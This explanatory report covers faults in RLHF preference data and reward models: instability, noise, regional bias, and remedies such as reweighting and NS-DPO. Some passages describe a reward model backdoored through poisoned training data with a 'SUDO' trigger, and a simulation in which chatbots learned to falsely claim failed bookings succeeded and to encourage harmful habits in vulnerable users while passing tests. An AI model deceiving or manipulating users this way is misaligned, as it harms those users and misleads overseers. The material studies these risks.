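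*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a project at ETH Zürich, gives this problem a formal definition. Let W be the response that people prefer and L the other, and let W′ and L′ be edited versions with the same content, between which people would still choose W′. The reward model is unstable on that pair if

r(W) > r(L) but r(W′) < r(L′)

The researchers tested four reward models on pairs from HH-RLHF that each model had ranked correctly. In one test, software identified the words that most affected the scores and GPT-4o reworded them, for up to 15 rounds. This reversed between 31% and 53% of the correct rankings, depending on the model. In another test, they added a warning such as "this response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. This reversed between 27% and 76% of the correct rankings.

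These percentages don't show how often ordinary rewording changes a ranking, because the researchers' procedures tried edits until one changed the ranking or the attempts ran out. The researchers also assumed the edits were harmless and did not collect new human judgements to confirm it. A person might reasonably trust a good answer less if it had a warning attached.

One of the four models had a backdoor because 10% of its training examples were poisoned. It ranked 74% of the original pairs correctly, more than any of the others, so a company choosing a reward model by accuracy on these pairs would have picked it. But adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of its correct rankings.

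### A detector for unstable scores

The researchers also trained a detector on the reward models' activations to identify pairs that somebody had edited to reverse their ranking. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features analysed the activations for each response, and a small classifier used the differences between the two responses to classify the pair. On reworded HH-RLHF pairs, the detector was right 92–95% of the time, compared with 51–56% for a classifier that used the raw activations.

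The researchers trained a small add-on to repair the scores. It adjusts each score using the autoencoder's features and leaves the reward model unchanged. The table gives results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. "Familiar" edits came from the same rewriting model or set of phrases as the training examples, and "unseen" edits came from different ones.

| | Familiar edits | Unseen edits |
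|---|---|---|
| Detector's accuracy, rewording | 94.6% | 72.5% |
| Detector's accuracy, added phrases | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Reversed rankings repaired, rewording | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| Reversed rankings repaired, added phrases | 81.3% | 68.7% |

The detector's accuracy on reworded text fell by 22 points when Claude did the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, so it had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as instability. The effects of style and instability are also hard to separate because the comparison included original pairs and edited pairs with reversed rankings, but no edited pairs whose rankings had stayed the same.

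False alarms would be a problem in routine use. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pairs have a reversed ranking and the detector is right 94.6% of the time on both kinds of pair. It would flag about 95 of the 100 reversed pairs and about 535 normal ones, so only 15% of its alarms would be real. On unseen rewriting, where the detector is less accurate, under 3% would be real.

The add-on corrected most reversals caused by added phrases. After training on those phrases, it preserved 96% of the rankings that were correct on the original pairs, and the model's score on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 87.0% to 86.4%. It repaired only 21% of the reversals caused by the backdoor on HH-RLHF, while a different method, which suppresses the 200 features that the edits activate most, repaired 95%. Neither method worked well on rewording, which is the closest of the three to how a chatbot's style changes between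 versions.

### Reward models on unfamiliar text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how a reward model performs on text unlike its training data. The researchers worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They tested one OpenAssistant reward model on English summaries, then translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

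They measured accuracy and calibration. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 predictions an 80% chance of being right, about 80 of them will be. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
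| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses harmed the reward model's performance much more than translating the prompts. The same was true of inserting, deleting or replacing random words. With moderate changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With extreme changes, confidence fell enough that calibration improved. These results suggest that a new chatbot version deserves at least as much attention from a company as a change in users' questions.

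LeVine and colleagues also proposed a warning signal, the energy score, which needs only the two reward scores:

energy = −ln(e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B)))

A high energy score should mean that the pair is unfamiliar. A translated pair had a higher energy score than an English one 73% of the time when only the response was translated, 63% when only the prompt was, and 77% when both were, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the energy score depends on the level of the two reward scores, and Bradley–Terry training fixes only the gap between them, so the energy can vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to familiarity.

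The 2023 figures describe one small model, but newer reward models can also do well on one test and poorly on another. The Skywork model scored 87% on RewardBench 2, but in the ETH Zürich tests it ranked only 62% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly and 28% of pairs based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Ambiguous labels probably explain part of the HH-RLHF figure. The TruthfulQA figure may also include labelling errors, because the wrong answers came from older language models and were labelled wrong using an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. The earlier finding that gains on HelpSteer3 did not carry over to Anthropic's helpfulness data is further evidence that good results on one test may not hold on another. A company should therefore test its reward model on fresh human choices about its own chatbot's latest responses.

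### Screening data with persona vectors

The company may care less about the reward model's scores than about whether the data will make its chatbot more sycophantic. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduces a method for monitoring and controlling such traits. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, researchers find the vector for a trait, which is a direction in the model's activations, by taking the difference between the activations when the model displays the trait and when it doesn't.

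Projection measures how far a response's activations lie along that direction. If a is the list of activations and v is the persona vector, then

projection = (a · v) / |v|

where a · v means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and |v| is the vector's length. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activations are (5, 6) for sycophantic responses and (2, 2) for others. The persona vector is (3, 4), with a length of 5. A chosen response with activations (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, and a rejected response with activations (1, 2) has one of 2.2. The chosen response lies 2.6 units further in the sycophantic direction.

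The gap for one pair means little, but the company can average it over a whole batch. If the average rose from 0.1 in March to 0.6 in September, the company would know, before it trained anything, that raters' choices had shifted towards sycophancy. The company has to use the same model and the same vector for both months, because activations from different models aren't comparable.

*Persona vectors* covers evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. It reports that the vectors can track fluctuations in a deployed model's personality, and it also uses them to predict and control personality shifts. A company that applied the method to preference pairs would have to test it again, because in RLHF the chatbot learns from a reward model rather than directly from the data. The reward model might fail to pick up a trait that the chosen responses share, or amplify one that they barely show.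 The method also detects only traits that someone has defined in advance, whereas feature extraction can reveal unsuspected preferences.

### Cost, timing and evidence

| Method | What it requires | Earliest warning | Evidence that it predicts later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction (Movva and colleagues) | Embeddings and a language model | Before rating for measurable preferences, after rating for expressed ones | Reversing 1,000 labels changed a reward model's safety score |
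| Inverse Constitutional AI | A language model and a few dozen pairs | After rating | It predicts choices in new pairs, but nobody trained a chatbot |
| Persona vectors | The main model's activations and a defined trait | After rating, before training | The researchers used them to predict personality shifts |
| SEAL | AI labels for every response, and two reward models | After reward model training | None beyond the reward model's own scores |
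| Instability detector | The reward model's activations and edited examples | After reward model training | None beyond the reward model's own rankings |
| Energy score | Two reward scores per pair | After reward model training | It detects translated text moderately well |

The methods differ in how their workload grows. Movva and colleagues tested five descriptions of each of 32 features on 300 pairs, which takes 48,000 short AI judgements whether the dataset has 10,000 pairs or a million. SEAL required labels for more than 320,000 responses, although a company could label a random sample. The energy score takes almost no extra computing once the reward model has scored the responses. The instability detector doesn't need much computing, but someone must train an autoencoder for each reward model and keep producing new kinds of edits.

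For routine monitoring, feature extraction offers the best combination of low cost and early warning. The company can also use it to check whether the responses differ in bluntness before paying anyone to judge them, which can prevent a wasted collection. SEAL and the instability detector are more useful just before the company starts training the chatbot, when it can still replace a faulty reward model. None of the experiments with these three methods followed a problem through to a finished chatbot. A company that finds a suspicious feature should therefore train one small model with the affected pairs and one without them before deciding how serious the feature's effect is.

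## How much does faulty feedback change the trained model?

Researchers have run many experiments in which they damage the feedback in a known way, train a model on it and measure how the model's behaviour changes. Detecting a fault early would have little value if it hardly changed the trained model.

### Labels reversed by chance

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, started from published estimates that roughly 20–40% of preference labels are wrong when compared with a more reliable judgement, such as an expert's. To vary that rate, they needed to know the correct answer to every comparison, so they trained a large reward model on human choices and treated its scores as correct. A much smaller language model then wrote pairs of summaries and chat responses. The researchers labelled each pair using the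 reward model, then introduced errors by reversing labels at random, reversing them more often when the two scores were close, or adding random amounts to the scores before comparing them.

They trained the small model on these labels with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the trained model's response above the original model's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, a ten-point rise in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same rise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A ten-point rise in errors is therefore much more serious in a slice whose labels are already unreliable. The trained model won more than half the time even with 45% of labels wrong, and fell below half only when the labels were random. All three kinds of error lowered the win rate by about the same amount at a given error rate.

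The researchers also tried to limit the damage. A heavier penalty for moving away from the original model didn't help in general, and switching off more of the network at random during training made the results worse. Discarding close comparisons helped against two of the three kinds of error, but not against purely random reversals, which affect every pair equally. The best results came from keeping only pairs in which the better response had at least an 80% chance of winning, even though this removed more than half the data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters pick the worse response 45% of the time when the score gap is 0.2 but only 12% of the time when it is 2, so discarding close pairs removes a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones.

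A real developer would probably gain less from this filter, because Gao and colleagues calculated the chances with the same reward model they used to define the correct preferences. The filter could also hide regional differences. If regions A and B supply equal numbers of judgements, the blunter answer is preferred in 60% of them overall, so an 80% threshold would delete the comparisons on which the regions disagree.

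Newer experiments show the same pattern. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports four sets of results for DPO trained on partly reversed labels. Win rate fell by 5.0 to 8.5 points when the share of reversed labels rose from 0% to 20%, and by another 8.5 to 10.9 points when it rose from 20% to 40%. *CompassDPO* (2026) and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that standard DPO was highly sensitive to reversed labels, while methods designed to tolerate them lost less performance.

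### Errors that share a direction

None of these errors consistently favoured one type of response, so the finding that all kinds of error do similar harm doesn't cover raters who share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are worried about that case.

Suppose careful raters pick the blunter answer 55% of the time, and the untrained chatbot gives blunt and gentle answers equally often. Training multiplies the odds of a blunt answer by

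e^(β × score gap)

where β describes how hard the training pushes towards high scores. This is a simplified version of a formula in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. With β at 5, the results are as follows.

| Judgements | Raters pick blunter | Score gap | Trained chatbot is blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| 20% reversed at random | 53% | 0.12 | 65% |
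| 20% always favour the gentler answer | 44% | −0.24 | 23% |

The random errors weaken the preference for the blunter answer, but it still scores higher. The errors that all favor the gentler answer reverse the ranking, and training then enlarges the mistake. These errors change fewer labels, 11% compared with 20% in the random case, because the lenient raters would have picked the gentler answer 45% of the time anyway.

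The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the blunt answer 99% of the time before training, the same faulty scores would lower that only to 97%. Shapira and colleagues argue that when a model already gives a factual answer with high probability, it has little room to become sycophantic about it.

They also tested real reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a language model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

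### Learning to exploit a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users and wrote the users' backgrounds. The researchers collected ratings of the latest version's replies, trained the next version on them and repeated the process, much as a company might after deployment. They started mainly from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training.

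When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, its booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

A follow-up experiment reduced the share of users who would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit, such as drug use, to 2% in therapy-like conversations. These users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the backgrounds did not describe them as gullible.

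Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, even in chatbots trained entirely on users who rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users did so, the trained chatbot's scores were no different from the original's. Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and more often steered users away from booking, a behaviour that is harder to detect.

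These results are a strong reason to monitor slices of the data separately. Suppose 2% of users begin to give positive ratings 70% of the time instead of 50%, while everyone else stays at 50%. The overall rate would rise only to 50.4%, and the company would need about 245,000 ratings in each period to detect the change reliably. It would need only about 90 ratings per period if it looked at the affected users alone, and a random sample of 4,500 ratings would contain that many.

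Choosing the slices of data is harder, because no company records which users are gullible. A company could separate out conversations about mental health, or users who talk to the chatbot for hours a day, and hope that one of these slices contains enough of the affected people. It should also read the replies in each slice, because a rise in positive ratings looks like an improvement even if the replies have become worse.

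The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often. No real users took part, and the largest model, a version of Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters. The researchers call one of their four settings unrealistic. Real cases such as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update are therefore important evidence. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, since those raters may believe a mistake in the prompt. A developer could test this by recording whether each rater wrote the prompt.

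### What alignment training did to regional differences

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares published versions of models from before and after alignment, which usually means supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by preference training. It covers nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and none of the feedback was deliberately damaged.

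The dialect test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Nigerian and Indian speakers of English. The model had to work out the secret word from the hints. Before alignment, accuracy was about 5–8% for all three groups. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. The largest gap between dialects grew from about one point to as many as 17. Preference training had a much smaller effect, although it significantly improved one model's performance on American English.

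The results for **languages** were better. Scores on a reading test improved in most of the nine languages, and no model got significantly worse in any of them. On a second test, finding answers in a passage, two of the four chatbots improved in most languages, but another declined significantly in six. The fine-tuning examples probably explain the difference. About 13% of the examples for Tülu 2, one of the models that improved, were in languages other than English, apparently by accident. The model that declined was fine-tuned on examples that were 99.9% English. All four chatbots got worse at Bengali on the second test, and only 71 of Tülu 2's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali.

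For opinions, the researchers compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The table shows how much more closely Llama 2's answers matched American opinion than opinion in three other countries. A negative figure means the model's answers were closer to opinion in the other country.

| Compared with | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
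| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other models moved in the same direction, but agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States.

A fault in a reward model does not always reach the chatbot. Ryan and colleagues used the reward model behind Starling, one of the four chatbots, to score different countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2023 poll (a correlation of 0.85). Yet Starling's ranking stayed close to that of the Mistral model it came from. The researchers think this is because preference training did not include such questions. An audit of the reward model would have found a real bias that made little difference to the chatbot.

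Later work supports the concern about dialects, but the direction of the bias is less clear. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that text resembling African American English was rare in public preference datasets. In *The Dialect Tax* (2026), eight of ten reward models gave significantly different scores to matching texts in standard American English and African American English. Averaged across the models, scores were higher for the standard version on algorithm problems and for the African American version on logic and planning.

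The cultural effects also differ between model families. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning. Llama moved furthest towards putting a person's own preferences ahead of cultural norms, Qwen moved slightly in the same direction, and DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norms. The shift towards American opinion that the 2024 study found may therefore not occur in models trained on other data.

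### Faults from before preference training

If most of the dialect gap comes from example answers, a company that monitors only its preference data will miss it. Sycophancy may also come mostly from example answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged.

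This contradicts the common view that human raters are the main cause of sycophancy, but the models are small, and GPT-4o rated at least some of the comparisons behind Tülu 3, so its results are weak evidence about human judgements. They also don't refute Shapira and colleagues, who predict that sycophancy will fall on questions where the reward model favours corrections. Later training stages can also affect sycophancy. OLMo 3's tendency to agree with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% after preference training had ended, during training with automatically checked answers. Testing the model after every stage would show the company which stage introduced a fault.

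### How production training differs

Except for the studies of released models, most of these experiments introduced one known fault into a simple training process. A real project may have high turnover, new instructions and secret AI use in the same month. It may also combine several signals, as Meta did when it used Love reactions alongside helpfulness and safety scores, and those scores could restrain a chatbot that learned to please users in harmful ways. But Han and colleagues did little filtering of the reactions and deliberately kept adversarial examples, so a fault in users' feedback could still enter the reward model that predicted those reactions.

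The growing use of AI feedback may make errors more consistent, because a single AI judge may repeat the same mistake in every comparison, while tired people make different ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) warns that labels from AI models can introduce systematic bias as well as random noise. Three of the four chatbots that Ryan and colleagues studied had learned from GPT-4's judgements.

Automatic checks avoid preference judgements, but they can't measure tact, and they depend on correct reference answers. Researchers disagree about how much errors in those answers matter. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that, in most settings, models trained with up to 30% of the answers wrong did almost as well as those trained on correct ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama and Qwen did worse on graph problems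 once half were wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier studies overstated how well training tolerates wrong answers. They rechecked one dataset of supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. With those removed, training on data with 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy in mathematics by 1.5%, and training on only wrong answers lowered it by 9.8%. The two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, since in both a small share of wrong answers did limited harm.

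Zhu and Kang also studied real human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). One researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, and they disagreed only twice. The five models tested were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. Preference data are harder to correct, because two careful people can disagree about which reply is more tactful without either being wrong.

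## What can developers do when they find a shift?

Suppose a company confirms that raters in region B pick the blunter answer half as often as raters in region A. Neither group is necessarily wrong. Whether the company should correct the raters, keep their choices or weight them differently depends on why it collected their preferences.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. As an extension of the designers, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. As a source of evidence, they help the designers learn facts or find out what a community believes or prefers. As an authority, they represent the wider population, and the developer has agreed to follow their decisions even when it disagrees. That authority comes from who the raters are, so they must be a random or representative sample.

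Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes Anthropic's approach, by contrast, as evidence, since its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement.

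### One disagreement, different actions

Each role leads to a different response to the gap between region A's 80% and region B's 40%.

| Role of the raters | What the gap means | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Some raters are not applying the company's standard | Decide how blunt the chatbot should be, then retrain or replace raters who depart from that |
| Evidence about a fact, such as which reply improves the letter more | Some raters are wrong | Ask people with relevant expertise, such as recruiters |
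| Evidence about preferences | The regions have different tastes | Sample both regions fairly and keep the percentages, not just the majority's choice |
| Authority | The public is divided | Draw raters at random from the population, settle the question by a fair rule and accept the result |

For tone, Coyne recommends extension, possibly combined with evidence about what customers like, because there is no correct tone and a developer has a legitimate interest in how its model talks. That reasoning supports a company's right to choose a blunt chatbot, but people in region B may not find one useful, so a company that wants to serve them still needs evidence of their preferences.

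Coyne recommends other roles for raters on other questions. They would provide evidence about facts on questions about a medication dose, provide evidence about preferences on questions about offensive language, and have the authority to decide whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. One comparison can involve several of these questions, so the paper proposes rating each separately, with different raters, instructions and checks. This would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much each rating counts.

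Problems arise when a developer gives raters incompatible roles. Suppose a company wants raters to represent the public but also requires 75% agreement with its designers. If the designers always prefer the blunter reply, the average rater in region A passes and the average rater in region B fails. Agreement between raters is also a poor check of quality when the public they represent is divided. A rater given a vague instruction, such as to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", may not know whether to apply the company's standard, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why agreement is often low.

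### When the AI has changed the preference

Raters may have come to like praise because the chatbot kept praising them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of this problem. In the usual model of decision-making, an AI takes an action, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their model, the action can also change the person's preferences, with probability

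T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the situation, θ is the person's preferences and a is the AI's action, while s′ and θ′ are the situation and preferences after the action. The same event can therefore score well under one set of preferences and badly under another.

Suppose a month of praise is enough to change a user's taste, and the user would give these scores.

| | Original taste | Taste after a month of praise |
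|---|---|---|
| A month of honest feedback | 6 | 3 |
| A month of praise | 5 | 9 |

Two months of honest feedback earn the chatbot 12 points from the user. Two months of praise earn it 14, with 5 in the first month and 9 in the second. A chatbot trained to maximise its scores over time would learn to praise, even though the user's original taste would put the two months of praise at only 10 points. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward AI systems for influencing users in questionable ways when users' preferences can change.

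The company could look for such influence by keeping a random group of users on the old chatbot. If only the people using the new one come to prefer praise, the new chatbot is the likely cause. Statistical tests can't determine which preferences should count, so the company would still have to decide.

### Which remedy suits which shift?

Some remedies only make sense after the company has found a shift and its cause, while others can run all the time.

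| Remedy | What it can address | Does the company have to detect a shift first? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain or replace raters | Composition or judgement shift | Yes, and identify the raters responsible |
| Collect new judgements | Any shift | Yes, unless it collects on a fixed schedule |
| Relabel old comparisons | Judgement shift and labelling errors | Yes, or it must have trusted new labels to check against |
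| Reweight groups | Composition shift and regional bias | No, if it sets each group's share in advance |
| Discount old choices (NS-DPO) | Judgement shift | No, but it must know when raters made each choice |
| Adapt the reward model to new text (DIAL) | Prompt or response shift | No |
| Train on a country's distinctive choices (SCPO) | Regional bias | No, but it must know each rater's country |

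### New raters, new judgements or new labels

Retraining raters works well when they have misunderstood a rule. If they understood it and disagree, retraining teaches them to record the company's preference instead of their own. That is the aim under extension, but it destroys the information a company needs to learn about public taste. Retraining after a false alarm could even change the judgement of raters who had not drifted.

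Collecting new judgements is slower than adjusting the existing data, but it can fill gaps that calculation can't. If nobody in region B has compared the latest chatbot's responses, the company has to ask people there. A new collection can repeat the old fault if it uses the same vendor, deadlines and instructions. The company should include anchor items, which are items repeated from the old collection, so that it can compare the two sets of judgements.

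Relabelling keeps the old prompts and responses but replaces doubtful choices. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe a large system that combines human and AI labelling. People first verify a set of "gold" comparisons, using search engines and AI tools where necessary but making the final decision themselves. The researchers train a reward model on AI-labelled data and test it on the gold set. For each gold comparison, they then retrieve similar pairs from a large unverified pool. If p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct choice, the number of pairs is

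8 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

A comparison with p at 0.7 therefore adds three similar pairs, and one that the model gets wrong adds eight. Several language models label these pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. The researchers repeated this eight times and gathered about a million pairs. They then used reward models to filter tens of millions more without further human work, and ended up with 26 million pairs. Reward models trained on this data scored highest on seven benchmarks. Based on their comparisons, the researchers attribute these results to careful labelling as well as the amount of data.

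The system was not designed for drift. If its gold set were out of date, relabelling would do harm by moving new choices back towards the old standard. In the large-scale stage, the researchers also keep a label without rechecking it when their best reward model is confident enough in the recorded choice. If that model had learned March's preferences, they would keep March's labels unchecked. Relabelling can also erase regional differences, because it gives each comparison a single corrected label even where regions A and B disagree.

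### Reweighting a small sample

Suppose the company wants to serve regions A and B equally, but 70 of its 100 judgements come from region A. Write p_g for region g's share of the sample, q_g for its share of intended users and m_g for its preference for the blunter answer. The preference the company wants to estimate is

Σ q_g × m_g = Σ p_g × (q_g / p_g) × m_g

The right-hand side is an average over the existing sample in which each judgement from region g has the weight q_g / p_g.

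| | Region A | Region B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Choices of the blunter answer | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Weight per judgement | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 | 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67 | |
| Weighted judgements | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weighted choices of the blunter answer | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Reweighting lowers the overall preference from 68% to 60%. When the company trains a reward model, it multiplies the loss on each choice by that choice's weight, which reduces the gap between the two scores from 0.75 to 0.41.

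Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted judgements that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to about 119, so the 100 weighted judgements give about as much information as 84 unweighted ones. This loss of information grows quickly as region B's share shrinks.

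| Judgements from region B, out of 100 | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Effect of one changed choice in region B on the overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.67 | 84 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 5 | 36 | 5 points |
| 2 | 25 | 8 | 25 points |

In the last row, one careless click could move the result by 25 points. Capping the weights would limit this effect but leave region B under-represented. Reweighting also assumes that the region's few raters resemble its other users. If those raters are all young English speakers, giving them more weight won't make them more representative of the region.

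Even with perfect weights, a single score per answer still goes against what most people in region B prefer. Coyne cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to the groups on which the model performs worst. Applied strictly here, it would give the two answers equal scores, since any gap would increase the loss in one region. This treats the regions evenly but gives the chatbot no basis for choosing between the answers. A reward model that accounts for the user's region could serve both regions.

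### Giving old choices less weight

NS-DPO (non-stationary direct preference optimisation), the method that Son and colleagues propose, applies weights by date. Its loss is

L = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1) × ln σ(h_i)

where T is the present, t_i is when the rater made choice i, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. The function σ(h) is 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula, and

h_i = τ × [ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))]

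Here π is the probability of a response under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and τ controls how closely the new model stays to the starting one. The loss is small when training has made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. If γ is 1, every choice counts equally and this is ordinary DPO. If γ is 0.95, a choice made 14 steps before the newest one has about half the newest one's weight, and a choice made 50 steps before has about 8% of it.

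Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 100 time steps of simulated drift. They measured how often the trained model ranked pairs correctly according to the preferences at step 101.

One experiment tested NS-DPO on answers to survey questions about global issues. The preferences came from the United States for the first 33 steps, moved gradually towards those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and matched the second country for the last third. NS-DPO was right more than 60% of the time for each pair of countries, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. The experiment included only answers whose popularity differed between the two countries by at least 20 percentage points, so real national differences would usually be harder to detect.

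In another experiment, the researchers switched the reward model that supplied the labels at step 51, 66 or 81, which reversed 50% to 100% of the preferences. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. It beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 points when most preferences reversed and the switch came late, because ordinary DPO mainly learned the old preferences. When 70% or fewer reversed, the two methods did about equally well. In a third experiment, preferences moved gradually from helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO led by more than 10 points.

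NS-DPO doesn't require an alarm, but the developer has to choose γ. For abrupt changes in the helpfulness and safety data, the researchers calculated it from the known date of the change:

γ = 1 − ln(100) / (100 − date of change)

This gives a γ of 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, any choice from before the change has less than 1% of the newest choice's weight. In practice, a company would have to estimate the date of the change first, perhaps with CUSUM. The other two experiments used 0.95 throughout, so good results did not always depend on knowing the date. In simpler simulations, accuracy stayed above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. Using only the most recent choices worked about as well in the end, but the results depended more on how many choices the researchers kept.

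The researchers also prove a limit on the method's error for a simplified class of models. If the total drift stays the same, this limit shrinks with the fourth root of the number of choices, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For standard methods when there is no drift, the limit shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as much.

Son and colleagues argue that the method does no harm when preferences are stable, because it matched ordinary DPO in a test without drift. But a reward model supplied the labels in that test, and human choices are noisier. With γ at 0.95 and equal amounts of data at each step, 100 steps have an effective sample size of about 39 steps. Losing that much data could matter more when labels are noisier.

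Discounting can also create regional bias. Suppose region B supplied all the judgements in the first 50 steps and region A supplied an equal number in the last 50. With γ at 0.95, region B's share of the total weight falls from 50% to 7%, and the overall preference for bluntness rises from 60% to 77%, although preferences haven't changed in either region. The company can prevent this by reweighting the regions after it applies the discount. But NS-DPO also gives the newest choices the most weight when they come from hurried raters, or from users whom the chatbot has taught to enjoy flattery, and reweighting the regions doesn't fix that.

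### Adapting the reward model to new responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces DIAL, a method for adapting a reward model to new text without new human labels. The developer supplies old comparisons that people have judged and new responses that nobody has judged. Training then repeats three steps.

1. A small network called a critic learns to score old and new texts differently. The gap between its average scores estimates how far apart the two sets are.
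2. The reward model adjusts its internal representation of the texts to shrink that gap.
3. The reward model learns from the old human choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

If this works, the reward model can apply what it learned from old responses to new ones, because it represents both similarly.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL during reinforcement learning on 227 prompts, some of which only sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. A small Gemma model had to answer the harmless requests and refuse the harmful ones. After each of 20 rounds, the researchers collected one new response per prompt and adapted the reward model to these responses. The Gemma model learned faster than it did with a fixed reward model and performed better on an evaluation set. This suggests that DIAL can help with response shift, but each prompt had a correct action, so the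 test did not cover differences in taste.

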